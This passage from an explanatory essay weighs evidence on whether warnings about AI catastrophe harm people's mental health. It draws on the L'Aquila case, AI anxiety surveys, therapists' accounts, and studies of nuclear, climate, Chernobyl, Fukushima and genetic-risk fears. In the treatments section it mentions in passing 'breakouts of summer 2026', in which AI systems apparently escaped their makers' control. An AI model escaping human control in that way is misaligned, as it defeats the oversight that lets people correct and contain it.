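False comfort can also do harm. In early 2009 a series of small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. After a stronger one on 30 March, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department called a meeting of experts, who reportedly concluded that the tremors didn't raise the risk of a major earthquake. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told the public not to worry. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

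In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, prosecutors accused them of giving "inaccurate, incomplete and contradictory" information about the danger. Many people abroad thought the seven had gone on trial for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do.

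On 10 November 2014 appeal judges overturned the convictions of the six and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which Mackinnon (2014) reports was suspended. According to The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*, the judges found a proven link between an expert's words and the victims' actions only in his case. Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015 and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports. INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court* lists the names of those acquitted.

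Civil courts have ruled differently for different families. One judge ordered the government to pay compensation after finding that De Bernardinis's statements could have influenced residents' actions, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*. But in July 2024 another court upheld a ruling that the prime minister's office was not to blame for the deaths of seven young people, according to ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024).

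If De Bernardinis had said that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible, each family could have decided whether to spend a few nights outdoors. Some commentators doubt that better communication would have saved anyone. *Why the L'Aquila Case is NOT about Risk Communication* argues that only an evacuation would have saved all the victims, and that evacuating a city over such a small risk would have been irrational. That may be right about official policy, but it doesn't excuse telling people not to worry. Lucy Jones, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, told Physics World that the scientists' analysis had been technically correct, but that seismologists must also take responsibility for how people communicate their findings.

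The equivalent in AI is Jensen Huang's claim that the chance of an AI doomsday is 0%. The softer warnings don't go that far, because they leave out extinction rather than deny it, but an omission can still mislead. A bookkeeper who hears only about the threat to jobs may retrain as an electrician and think she has dealt with the danger. Playing down danger also makes people less trusting. The US Army repeatedly assured people living near its chemical weapons that there was no danger, even after gas had leaked, and Clarke fears that they won't believe the Army in a real emergency. An AI company that plays down a break-in also risks being disbelieved later.

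### Calm, complete and effective

A warning can be calm, complete and effective at once if the listener can fix the problem, as the parents with the suspect boiler could. Most people have no such remedy for AI risk, so each of the softer approaches loses at least one of those qualities.

Messages about jobs and children leave out part of the warning, and it isn't clear that they keep people any calmer. The full warning, with a real incident and a list of policies, is less calming, and it horrified focus groups. Caring for listeners can be both calm and honest, but it has much less effect on policy, because even a well-run lesson on AI doesn't change laws. The size of these tradeoffs is still unclear, since neither set of message tests measured distress. A trial could give the different versions to similar groups of people and ask them two weeks later what they believed, how they had slept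 and whether they had contacted a legislator.

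## How much psychological harm fear of AI does

Researchers in several countries have measured people's AI anxiety alongside their symptoms of anxiety and depression. People with more AI anxiety tend to have more of these symptoms, but the link is only moderate. Few of the studies measure fear of catastrophe separately, and most can't show whether the AI anxiety or the symptoms came first. They still provide more evidence about psychological harm than opinion polls such as McClain and Park's, which measured concern but not symptoms.

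### What an AI anxiety score measures

The usual measure is the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang developed in Taiwan. People rate 21 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 21 to 147. The statements fall into four groups. The examples here come from *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* (Jin, Wu and Jin, 2026).

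| Part of the scale | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | "Learning to use AI technology/products makes me anxious" |
| Job replacement | 6 | "I worry that AI technology/products will replace some people's jobs" |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | "I worry that AI technology/products may be abused or misused" |
| AI configuration | 3 | "I find humanoid AI technology/products terrifying" |

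"Sociotechnical blindness" is an awkward name for fears about misuse, malfunction and loss of control. It refers to the idea that people with these fears forget how much AI depends on humans.

None of the 21 statements mentions human extinction. The closest are a fear that AI could get out of control and malfunction, and a fear that it could lead to robots acting on their own. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025) includes the full list.

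A high total may therefore have little to do with fear of catastrophe. A translator who strongly agrees with all fourteen statements about learning and jobs and strongly disagrees with the other seven scores 105, far above the German average of about 70. A man who lies awake every night thinking about extinction, but strongly agrees only with the four statements on misuse and loss of control and strongly disagrees with the rest, scores 45, well below average.

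Some researchers shorten the scale in ways that make this worse. *The Relationship Between Career Adaptability and Work Engagement Among Young Chinese Workers* measures "AI anxiety" with five statements, all from the learning and job parts. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) gave eleven statements to 109 secondary school students. They agreed most with the statement that AI might make people "even lazier", which averaged 4.46 out of 7. Fear that AI would make people dependent averaged 4.03, and anxiety about learning to use it averaged 3.09. Someone who read only that these students had AI anxiety might think they feared the end of the world.

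Hajek and colleagues point out that the scale also has no agreed cut-off above which anxiety counts as a problem. Researchers can therefore use it to tell whether one group scores higher than another, but not how many people have a harmful amount of AI anxiety.

So Hye Jo, a psychiatrist at Yeungnam University in South Korea, gives catastrophe a category of its own. Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review published in August, divides the anxiety into five kinds:

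- anxiety about keeping up with the technology
- anxiety about losing a job or a role
- distrust of systems that watch people or make decisions nobody can explain
- unease about machines that seem human
- fear for human survival and the future of society

One kind of fear about AI can lead to another. For example, an office worker who can't keep up with new tools may start to fear for her job. Jo says that news stories, public debates, imagined scenarios and warnings from prominent experts may all strengthen fear of catastrophe. But Jo doesn't estimate how much of that fear comes from experts' warnings, and the wellbeing argument depends on that estimate.

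### How closely AI anxiety goes with distress

The largest of these studies is the German one. In January 2025 Hajek and colleagues surveyed 3,270 adults aged 18 to 74, with quotas to match the population by age, sex and federal state. Participants filled in the AI scale and standard questionnaires on symptoms of anxiety and depression.

AI anxiety had a correlation of 0.34 with anxiety symptoms and 0.32 with depressive symptoms, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly. Its correlation with life satisfaction was −0.16, so people with more AI anxiety tended to be slightly less satisfied with their lives. These links are moderate to small. For comparison, earlier research had found a correlation of 0.76 between fear of the coronavirus pandemic and general anxiety symptoms.

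In the German survey, people aged 60 and over averaged 72.6 on the AI anxiety scale and those under 30 averaged 70.1, so AI anxiety was not mainly a young person's problem. The survey left out anyone under 18, so it can't test Yann LeCun's remark about depressed high school students. Hajek and colleagues suspect that people who fear technology are less likely to join online survey panels, which would make the true averages higher.

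A smaller study from Romania found a link of almost the same strength. Lițan (2025), in *Mental health in the “era” of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 217 adults between December 2024 and February 2025, recruiting them by email and through social and professional networks. Lițan measured technostress, the strain people feel from using technology, with a general questionnaire applied to AI. When technostress was one standard deviation higher, anxiety was on average about a third of a standard deviation higher (standardised coefficient 0.342).

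We can turn this into points, because Lițan also reports that anxiety scores averaged 5.1 with a standard deviation of 4.6. The best guess for the anxiety score of someone with average technostress is 5.1. For someone with more technostress than about 84% of people, which is one standard deviation above average, it is 6.7. That gap of 1.6 points is small compared with the ordinary differences between people, since two participants picked at random would typically differ by four or five points.

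If both scores followed a bell curve, this coefficient would mean that about 61 of every 100 people with above-average technostress also had above-average anxiety, compared with about 39 of every 100 people with below-average technostress. The German correlation gives practically the same figures. Using only a person's AI anxiety score to guess whether she was more anxious than average would give the wrong answer nearly four times in ten, compared with five in ten for a coin toss.

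The Romanian figures are weak evidence about fear of catastrophe. Lițan measured five kinds of technostress, and the feeling of never being able to disconnect was the most closely linked to anxiety, with a correlation of 0.298. The strain of coping with constant changes in technology had almost no correlation with anxiety (0.004). An employee whose manager sends her AI-written tasks at midnight could score very high on technostress without fearing that AI will cause a catastrophe.

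### Two surveys closer to catastrophe

An early study, *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024), tried to measure deeper fears. Among 300 people in Saudi Arabia, 96% had a fear of death connected with AI, 93% feared condemnation and 92.7% feared that life had no meaning.

These numbers are not credible as measures of AI anxiety. The researchers took a general questionnaire about existential anxiety and put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement. One statement was "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety". A person who often thinks about death because her father is ill might well agree, even with the added words. Nearly half the participants (47.7%) said they weren't aware of recent AI such as ChatGPT, so it is hard to see how recent AI could have made them anxious about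 death.

The answers also contradict one another. In the published table, 271 of the 300 people agreed that thoughts of death often made them anxious, and 115 agreed that they were not anxious about death because they were prepared for it, so at least 86 people agreed with both. The table also shows 247 people rejecting the statement "I know life has meaning". Either the added words confused people or the researchers recorded some of the answers the wrong way round.

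The sample also had problems. The researchers recruited whoever was easiest to reach on social media in the second half of 2023. They excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental health disorder to keep existing illness from distorting the results, but this also removed the people whom frightening news might harm most.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked more directly about an AI takeover. For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, they surveyed 402 Americans online in June 2023, after asking some of them to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who were lonelier, or who scored higher on neuroticism (a lasting tendency towards worry and low mood), had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. People with better social skills and higher self-esteem had more favourable views.

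That result connects views about catastrophe to mental health, but it concerns people's opinions of AI, and a lonely person may have a negative opinion of AI without being distressed by it. The data are also old. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reported the study in March 2026, nearly three years after the survey. By September 2026, most people in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

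### What therapists saw in autumn 2026

Therapists started to describe AI fears in the press soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, quotes Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly discusses clients' worries about AI. Thompson said that in her "clinical lifetime" she had "never seen an existential threat like this", and that clients outside the technology industry were worried too. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, coined "techistential dread" for the dizzying uncertainty about whether the next advance will help people or threaten them.

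These accounts are good evidence that some people are distressed enough to talk to a professional about AI, but not of how common that is. Suppose ten of a therapist's 25 clients bring up AI in one week. Her clients are people who sought help, often for something else, and anxious people tend to worry about whatever is in the news. If she works near the headquarters of AI companies, her clients also hear more about AI than most people do. We can't estimate a national figure from her 40%, because she never sees the people who aren't in therapy.

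Therapists' accounts could understate or overstate the harm. Many distressed people can't afford a therapist or don't want one, so therapists don't see some of those who are suffering badly. But journalists look for therapists who have something to say about AI, and a therapist whose clients talked only about divorce and money that autumn would probably not have appeared in the article.

A survey avoids some of these problems, but only if it measures psychological harm. Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026) reported in September that one in four Americans felt anxious about AI. Thriveworks is a therapy company, so it benefits if people think they need help with this. Its article covers everything from useless customer service chatbots to existential dread, and the figure doesn't separate mild annoyance from anxiety that keeps people awake. To get a useful rate, researchers could give a standard anxiety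 questionnaire to a random sample of adults, then ask those with severe symptoms what they worry about most.

### When a worry becomes a disorder

Therapists have to decide whether a client who is frightened of AI is ill or reacting normally to alarming news. Jo advises against treating AI anxiety as a disorder of its own, and sees it instead as a source of stress that can bring on or worsen anxiety, depression or obsessive-compulsive symptoms, especially in people who were already vulnerable. Jo also cautions that there is little evidence so far that AI anxiety causes any psychiatric condition.

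Jo advises clinicians to assess whether a patient's fear rests on realistic risks or has become persistent and out of proportion to the threat. The assessment also covers whether the patient avoids work, news or social situations because of the fear, whether he can still consider that he might be wrong, and whether he has problems such as poor sleep, falling performance at work, isolation or suicidal thoughts.

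It is hard to judge whether a person's fear of catastrophe is out of proportion to the danger. A clinician can look up the risk of a plane crash, but experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI range from zero to near certainty. A patient who puts the chance at 10% is within that range, and a psychiatrist has no special knowledge to correct him.

Fear of AI can be proportionate to the danger and still be bad enough to treat, so it is better to ask how well a person is functioning and whether they are in touch with reality. A teacher might believe there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. If she sleeps well, sees her friends and pays into her pension, she has a grim opinion but no disorder. If she has barely slept for a month and has stopped answering the phone, she needs help, even though her opinion is the same and may be right. A man who is certain that an AI is controlling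 him through his thermostat has lost touch with reality and needs a different kind of help, whatever the true risk from superintelligence.

### Treatments

Jo suggests several treatments, mostly borrowed from the care of other kinds of anxiety. Their usefulness depends on what the patient fears.

Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to examine the thoughts that keep them anxious. Someone who thinks "AI will completely replace my job" might learn to think that AI will take over some tasks while her judgement and relationships with clients still matter. She might also practise with AI tools, starting with an easy task such as summarising a document, and find them less daunting than she expected. That makes sense for fears about learning and work, but successfully summarising a document gives her no evidence about whether a later system will escape human control.

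Explaining the technology to patients has a similar limit. Jo wants them to see AI as one of many tools they can understand and manage, but a patient who has read about the breakouts of summer 2026 may reasonably object that even the makers of those systems didn't manage them.

Acceptance and commitment therapy looks more promising for fear of catastrophe, because the patient doesn't have to decide whether the fear is justified. She learns to notice the thought "AI will kill my children" as a thought, without arguing with it or obeying it. She then asks what she wants to do with her time, such as coaching her daughter's football team. Jo also describes meaning-centred therapy, which helps people find worth outside their jobs and is aimed more at those who feel useless than at those who expect to die.

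Jo recommends choosing a few reliable sources of AI news, limiting time spent checking them, and not searching before bed or when very anxious. People often search for reassurance and find something more frightening. Time offline and with other people may also help. Jo is especially concerned about patients who turn to a chatbot for comfort and gradually stop seeing friends or avoid treatment.

All of this is reasonable, and a therapist can do it without taking sides on the risk. But Jo acknowledges that there are few studies of treatment for AI anxiety. The case for these methods rests mainly on their record with other problems.

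### Three explanations of the correlation

The German and Romanian surveys were cross-sectional, meaning they measured each person once. They found that people with more AI anxiety also tended to have more distress, which has three possible explanations.

The first is that fear of AI causes distress, as the wellbeing argument holds. If this explained the entire German correlation, a warning that raised a reader's AI anxiety score by 6.5 points, a fifth of a standard deviation, would raise her general anxiety by about 0.07 of a standard deviation. That is roughly a third of a point on the scale Lițan used. She would probably not notice, but such small changes could add up to a lot of unhappiness across tens of millions of readers. This estimate is rough because the German scores mostly reflect worries about jobs and learning. Fear of extinction could be more harmful, or it could be easier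 to put out of mind.

The second possibility is that distress causes fear of AI. People who are already anxious or depressed tend to expect the worst, including from AI. The American finding on neuroticism fits this, since neuroticism is a fairly stable trait that most of the participants probably had long before ChatGPT.

Jin and colleagues studied 1,610 Chinese university students in November 2025, looking for signs of whether AI anxiety leads to depression or the reverse. They first used network analysis, which estimates which symptoms and fears are directly linked after accounting for all the others. Fatigue was the depressive symptom most closely tied to AI anxiety, and fear of falling behind was the AI fear most closely tied to depression. A second method, which estimates the direction of the links, suggested that fatigue led to the fear of falling behind and that trouble concentrating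 led to fear of humanlike AI.

This evidence of direction is weak. The researchers drew 10,000 new samples from their data and repeated the analysis on each one. An arrow with a direction score of 0.50 would point each way equally often. The arrow from fatigue to the fear of falling behind scored only 0.55, and the other arrow scored 0.63. Jin and colleagues say that a survey taken at one moment can't establish what came first. Both links also concern fears that have little to do with catastrophe.

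The third possibility is that something else causes both. A call centre worker on a temporary contract may be anxious about rent and afraid of AI because her job is insecure. In Germany, people who were divorced, widowed or less educated had higher AI anxiety, and they may have other reasons to be unhappy. The reported correlations don't adjust for any of this. *Social Media Fatigue and Depressive Symptoms Among Chinese University Students* discusses another possible cause, exhaustion from social media. A student worn out by constant messages may have little energy left for learning new AI tools, and may feel low for the same reason. A habit of choosing high numbers on questionnaires would also produce some correlation.

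More than one explanation may be true at once. Someone who is already depressed could be more upset by a warning about AI than most people would be, sleep worse because of it, and then find the next warning even more frightening. This is close to Jo's view that AI anxiety is a stress that worsens existing problems.

### Studies over time and experiments

Studies that follow the same people over time can help establish what came first, but the closest examples measure dependence on AI. Jin and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues, which found that depression in adolescents predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later depression. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (Liu, Gu and Shi, 2026) measured dependence in 1,451 students in January 2026 and their anxiety symptoms later. Students who depend on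 AI may not fear it, so neither study tests the wellbeing argument. Huang and colleagues' result does show that mental health problems can come before a troubled relationship with AI.

Experiments with messages about AI catastrophe have mostly measured beliefs. The largest are the Zurich experiments, in which extinction headlines raised people's ratings of existential risk. In the May 2024 round, Hoes and Gilardi also asked about "feelings toward AI", but the main text of their article reports only the ratings of AI's risks and benefits. Their data are public, so other researchers could analyse those answers. However, people could dislike AI just after reading a headline without feeling anxious a week later.

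A longer and more intense warning can change beliefs a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Nate Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, and people who attend such an event may be unusually open to its message.

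The survey covered the size of the risk, people's confidence in their estimates and whether the risk should be a global priority, but not their mood. Some of the audience presumably left believing that AI would probably kill them. A few questions about sleep two weeks later would have been more relevant to the wellbeing argument than any of the correlations from Germany or Romania.

### A study that would separate the explanations

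One part of a better study would follow several thousand randomly chosen adults for a year. Every month they would report their fear of an AI catastrophe, their worry about jobs, their sleep and their symptoms of anxiety and depression. If fear causes distress, people should tend to sleep worse than usual in the month after they were more afraid than usual. If distress causes fear, the bad sleep should tend to come first. Comparing people with themselves also controls for third factors that stay the same, such as schooling or a nervous temperament, but not for those that change, such as losing a job.

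An experiment can deal with those problems by randomly assigning people to read an accurate warning about AI catastrophe, an equally grim article about something else, or a dull article about AI. The grim article on another subject is included because any bad news might lower people's mood for an evening. Researchers would measure mood that night, then anxiety and sleep two weeks and three months later. They would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is about half a point on Lițan's anxiety scale.

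One article may be too little to hurt anyone, and an ethics committee might not allow researchers to frighten volunteers every day for a month. Researchers could instead recruit people who already read a lot of AI news and pay a random half of them to stop for a month. If those people slept better than the rest, that would be good evidence that the news had been harming them. But they would know they had stopped reading it, and some might report feeling better because they expected to. They would also miss news about jobs, so the researchers would have to ask which worries had faded.

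An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If 99 readers are not bothered by a warning and one develops insomnia that lasts for months, the average barely changes. The researchers should therefore count how many people in each group became unwell, as well as comparing averages. They should also include people with a history of anxiety or depression, check on them often and offer them treatment if they get worse.

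## What other frightening risks did to people's mental health

Nobody has run such a study on fear of AI, but researchers have done large parts of it on other fears. They have followed teenagers who dreaded nuclear war and young adults who worried about climate change, surveyed people who lived near wrecked reactors, and told healthy volunteers about their genetic risk of dementia. None of these fears is quite like anxiety about an AI catastrophe, but the results give some idea of how much harm that anxiety could do.

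### Nuclear war

In the 1980s researchers asked teenagers in several countries, including Finland, the United States and the Soviet Union, how they felt about nuclear war. Many were afraid of it, girls more often than boys. Researchers disagreed about whether the fear was bad for them. According to *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004), several cross-sectional studies had found more distress among the teenagers who were more afraid, but others argued that worrying about nuclear war went with good mental health. Both could be true of different teenagers, since some may worry because they follow the news and care what happens to strangers, and others because they are anxious in general.

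The Finnish team learned more by following the same people for about five years. In the six weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991, they asked pupils at ten high schools how often they had feared nuclear war in the previous four weeks. Just under half the pupils agreed to a follow-up, and 92% of those answered a mental health questionnaire in 1995. After the team excluded 23 who had already used mental health services by 1991, 626 people remained, whose average age at the start was nearly 17.

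In 1995, 24% of those who had not feared nuclear war at all scored high enough to suggest a common mental disorder, such as depression or anxiety. So did 32% of those who had feared it less than once a week and 42% of those who had feared it at least weekly.

Part of that gap arose because anxious teenagers fear more things. The team tested more than a dozen other possible causes, including sex, social class, low mood, self-esteem and recent life events, and adjusted for the two that mattered, a general tendency to be anxious and immature ways of coping such as denial. After this adjustment, weekly fear roughly doubled the odds of a disorder (odds ratio 2.01, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.21), which would turn a 24% chance into about 39%. Less frequent fear had an odds ratio of 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. A strong general tendency to be anxious had an odds ratio of 4.48,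 so it predicted later problems much better than fear of nuclear war did.

This is the best evidence that fear of a catastrophe can do lasting harm, because these teenagers' fear came first and no nuclear war followed that could have harmed them instead. Finnish adolescents got most of their information about nuclear war from the mass media, so news coverage may have contributed to their fear.

But the team didn't give pupils the 1995 questionnaire at the start of the study, and some of the frightened pupils may already have been unwell without seeking help. Poikolainen and colleagues accept that frequent fear may be only a sign of an underlying vulnerability. The questionnaire also covered only recent symptoms, so it can't show how long anyone had been ill.

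Fear of nuclear war returned when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) surveyed 3,091 adults that March. The odds ratio for probable depression was 1.22 for fear of nuclear war and 1.25 for fear of conventional war. Fear of nuclear war should have had the stronger link if the thought of civilisation ending did special damage. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* found that Czech students with more nuclear anxiety also had more depression and anxiety, but their nuclear anxiety was only weakly related to how often they followed news of the war. Both surveys were cross-sectional, so neither provides better evidence about cause than the Finnish research.

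### Climate change

*Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. It found that 45% said climate anxiety harmed their daily lives, which is the best-known figure on the subject. It also found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and that 56% said climate change made them think humanity was doomed.

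The sampling was reasonable for an online survey. A polling company set quotas for age, gender and region, and recruited from panels whose members answer questions for points. It didn't tell them the subject in advance, so people worried about the climate had no special reason to take part. The campaign group Avaaz paid for the survey but had no role in the analysis.

The wording is a bigger problem. Participants answered yes or no to a single statement, "My feelings about climate change negatively affect my daily life". The questionnaire published by Hickman, Marks and colleagues lists nine activities, including sleeping, school and having fun, and a bad effect on any one of them counted. A student who sometimes lost concentration in a lecture could therefore give the same answer as one who had stopped eating.

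Some people also seem to have said yes to almost anything. In the Philippines, 90% said climate change made them feel afraid and 48% said it made them feel indifferent, so at least 38% must have said both. People can have mixed feelings, but 38% seems too many for that to be the only explanation.

The overall figure was 45%, but it also varied widely by country, from 26% in the United States to 74% in India and the Philippines. It tended to be higher in poorer countries and those hit harder by climate change. A Filipino student whose home flooded in a typhoon might answer yes because of the flood rather than anything she had read. American figures may therefore better reflect the effect of fear alone, though they vary too. *Hope and Fear*, an article about Californian adolescents, cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of young American adults reported harm to their daily lives.

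Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure mental health, so their survey can't show whether climate anxiety makes anyone ill. *Emotional Needs in the Face of Climate Change* compares climate anxiety with general anxiety in a survey of 1,006 young Dutch adults. The median score was 11 for climate anxiety and 25 for general anxiety. The correlation between them was 0.39, slightly higher than the 0.34 between AI anxiety and general anxiety in Germany.

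Studies that followed people over time have mostly found much weaker links. *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025) used data from a study that has tracked people around Bristol, England, since before they were born. At about 30, participants said how concerned they were about climate change. One to two years later, they answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The researchers adjusted for earlier mental health, personality, income and other possible causes.

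Concern then made almost no difference to any of the three. Even before the adjustment, the very concerned averaged 6.0 on a 21-point anxiety scale, against 5.8 for those with little or no concern. Only about 420 of the 5,146 people in the sample had answered every question, so the researchers had to estimate the missing answers, which makes the sample less solid than its size suggests. They could reliably detect only effects of at least about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 1.3 points on the anxiety scale, so they would have missed the effect of 0.07 of a standard deviation that the German figures imply for a modest rise in AI anxiety. They also measured concern, which is milder than anxiety, so the study provides little evidence about people who lie awake worrying about the climate.

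A much larger British study found real but tiny effects. Helminen, Jokela and Elovainio (2026), in *Disentangling Climate Worry and Psychological Distress*, analysed a panel of 34,318 people surveyed twice, about six years apart. Beliefs about climate change explained less than 0.1% of the variation in each later symptom of distress. Symptoms explained slightly more of the variation in later beliefs, between 0.1% and 0.5%. Because the surveys were so far apart, the study could have missed a fear that ruined someone's sleep for a few months.

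Two findings in this study fit poorly with Yann LeCun's claim that people become depressed when they hear that catastrophe is inevitable. People who believed it was too late to do anything about climate change later felt slightly less under strain than others, while those who believed their own actions contributed to the problem later lost slightly more sleep. People who thought individuals could influence political decisions also seemed more vulnerable to the effects of their climate beliefs, although the researchers had expected those who felt politically powerless to suffer most. All these effects are very small, and LeCun was talking about AI. Still, they suggest that believing a danger can't be prevented can reduce strain, and that people who feel responsible for a danger may find it harder to stop thinking about it.

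Other studies have found more harm. Gordon, Bower and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, followed 323 young adults from 2020 to 2021, just after Australia's worst bushfire season. Those with more climate distress had rising symptoms of depression and stress, but not of anxiety, and their sleep was no worse. The researchers measured climate distress by asking whether thinking about climate change made people feel depressed, hopeless or stressed, so the measure partly overlaps with the symptoms it was meant to predict. The fires and the pandemic may also have caused some of the distress.

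*Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites a New Zealand study in which concern about the climate predicted a rise in distress a year later. Major-Smith and colleagues report that in a study of 11 European countries, worry about the climate was weakly linked to anxiety and had little link to depression or poor sleep, and that even the link to anxiety was hard to find in Britain. Together, these studies suggest that ordinary concern does most people little or no lasting harm, but they don't rule out a larger effect on the few who are severely distressed.

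### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The psychological harm has been much greater after nuclear accidents, but fear was only one of the causes. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, reviewed the effects of the 1986 reactor disaster. It called the effect on mental health "the largest public health problem created by the accident", according to the World Health Organization's account of the findings, *Chernobyl* (2005). The Forum estimated that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 people, and most of the five million residents of contaminated areas had received doses close to natural background levels.

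Many residents nonetheless believed that the accident had shortened their lives. The Forum described a "paralyzing fatalism", which it blamed partly on a lack of accurate information. Some people became overcautious about their health, while others drank heavily or ate mushrooms from badly contaminated forests.

People who lost their homes, villages and incomes after Chernobyl had reasons to despair apart from any fear of radiation. The authorities moved some 350,000 people, which the Forum called a "deeply traumatic experience", and the later moves did little to reduce exposure. Officials also labelled residents "victims", which encouraged them to see themselves as helpless, and poverty was widespread. Critics of alarm could cite Chernobyl as a case of fear doing more damage than the danger, but these other causes make the effect of fear hard to isolate.

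*Long-Term Psychological Consequences of Chernobyl*, a study of emigrants to Israel, helps somewhat to separate these causes because everyone in it had moved. It reports that people from the most contaminated places had more symptoms of trauma than those from less contaminated ones, so moving can't be the whole explanation. But people from the worst areas probably also left in more frightening and disorderly conditions.

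Japanese researchers had better data after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, when a tsunami wrecked a nuclear power station. Suzuki, Yabe and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological distress and the perception of radiation risks*, analysed an early 2012 survey of people from the evacuation zone. Of the 59,807 people in the analysis, 14.6% had severe psychological distress. The rate was 6.2% in other areas hit by the earthquake and tsunami, and just over 4% in Japan in normal times. The earthquake and tsunami alone therefore don't explain the much higher rate in the evacuation zone.

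*Associations Between External Radiation Doses and the Risk of Psychological Distress* (Miura, Nagao and colleagues, 2022) used data from the same survey and estimated how much radiation each person had received in the first four months, mostly from records of where they had been. The table shows the share of each group with severe distress. The rates for evacuation and for beliefs about radiation are calculated from the counts in the paper.

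| Group | Severe distress |
|---|---|
| Dose below 1 millisievert | 15.1% |
| Dose of 1 to 2 millisieverts | 14.0% |
| Dose of 2 millisieverts or more | 15.0% |
| Did not evacuate | 11% |
| Evacuated | 18% |
| Thought radiation was unlikely to harm their descendants | 7% |
| Thought radiation was likely to harm their descendants | 20% |

Beliefs about radiation made the largest difference, evacuation made a smaller one, and the dose made none. Adjusted for each other and for age, sex and general health, the odds ratios were 2.67 for belief in harm to descendants and 1.40 for evacuation. The rate among people who thought such harm unlikely was close to the 6.2% in the other disaster areas.

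The survey can't show that fear caused most of the excess distress, because it measured beliefs and distress at the same time. People who were already miserable may have been more likely to expect the worst for their grandchildren. Suzuki and colleagues found that people who had lost relatives, homes or income were also more likely to think that radiation would cause harm. Only 41% of those who received the questionnaire returned it, and the most distressed may have been more or less likely to reply than others.

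Other people's fear also did harm. *I'd like to let people know what we did*, a study of Fukushima medical students, describes a "radiation stigma" against evacuees. Some people suspected evacuees of contaminating others or of being likely to have children with birth defects. A young woman who didn't believe this could still suffer if her fiancé's parents believed it. Studies have found no rise in miscarriages, stillbirths or developmental disorders after the accident, so accurate information could have relieved both the woman and the parents.

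The distress lasted for years. *A Comparison of Mental Health among Earthquake, Tsunami, and Nuclear Power Plant Accident Survivors* found severe distress in 16.5% of Fukushima evacuees five years after the disaster, more than five times the normal Japanese rate. In the wider population of Fukushima Prefecture, *Worry about Radiation and Its Risk Factors* found that residents who had felt intense fear just after the accident still worried more about radiation than other residents ten years later, though the difference had shrunk.

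One Japanese team, led by Murakami, estimated how many years of happy life were lost to distress and to radiation. *Effect of Radiological Countermeasures on Subjective Well-Being and Radiation Anxiety* reports that evacuees lost roughly 10 to 100 times as much happy life to distress as to deaths from radiation-induced cancer. But the estimate counts distress from every cause, including the loss of a home. It also counts only the cancers that remained after people had fled, leaving out those that staying might have caused.

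### Being told about a genetic risk

Studies of genetic testing come closest to an experiment on warnings, because researchers give people frightening news and then measure the effects. In REVEAL, a series of randomised trials in the United States, researchers told healthy adults about their risk of Alzheimer's disease. Most had a parent or sibling with the illness. The researchers tested for e4, a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk without making the disease certain.

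This design separates the effects of learning about a hazard from the effects of the hazard itself very well. Nobody in the trials had the disease yet, so any sudden distress after the result came from the news. An anxious temperament also didn't affect who received bad news, because the result depended on the genes people had inherited.

The review *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* reports that in studies, mostly from REVEAL, learning this risk had little effect on average on people's depression, anxiety or stress over about a year. It also reports that people who learned their result could come to think worse of their memory, and could do worse on memory tests. Mood questionnaires may therefore miss some of the effects of such news.

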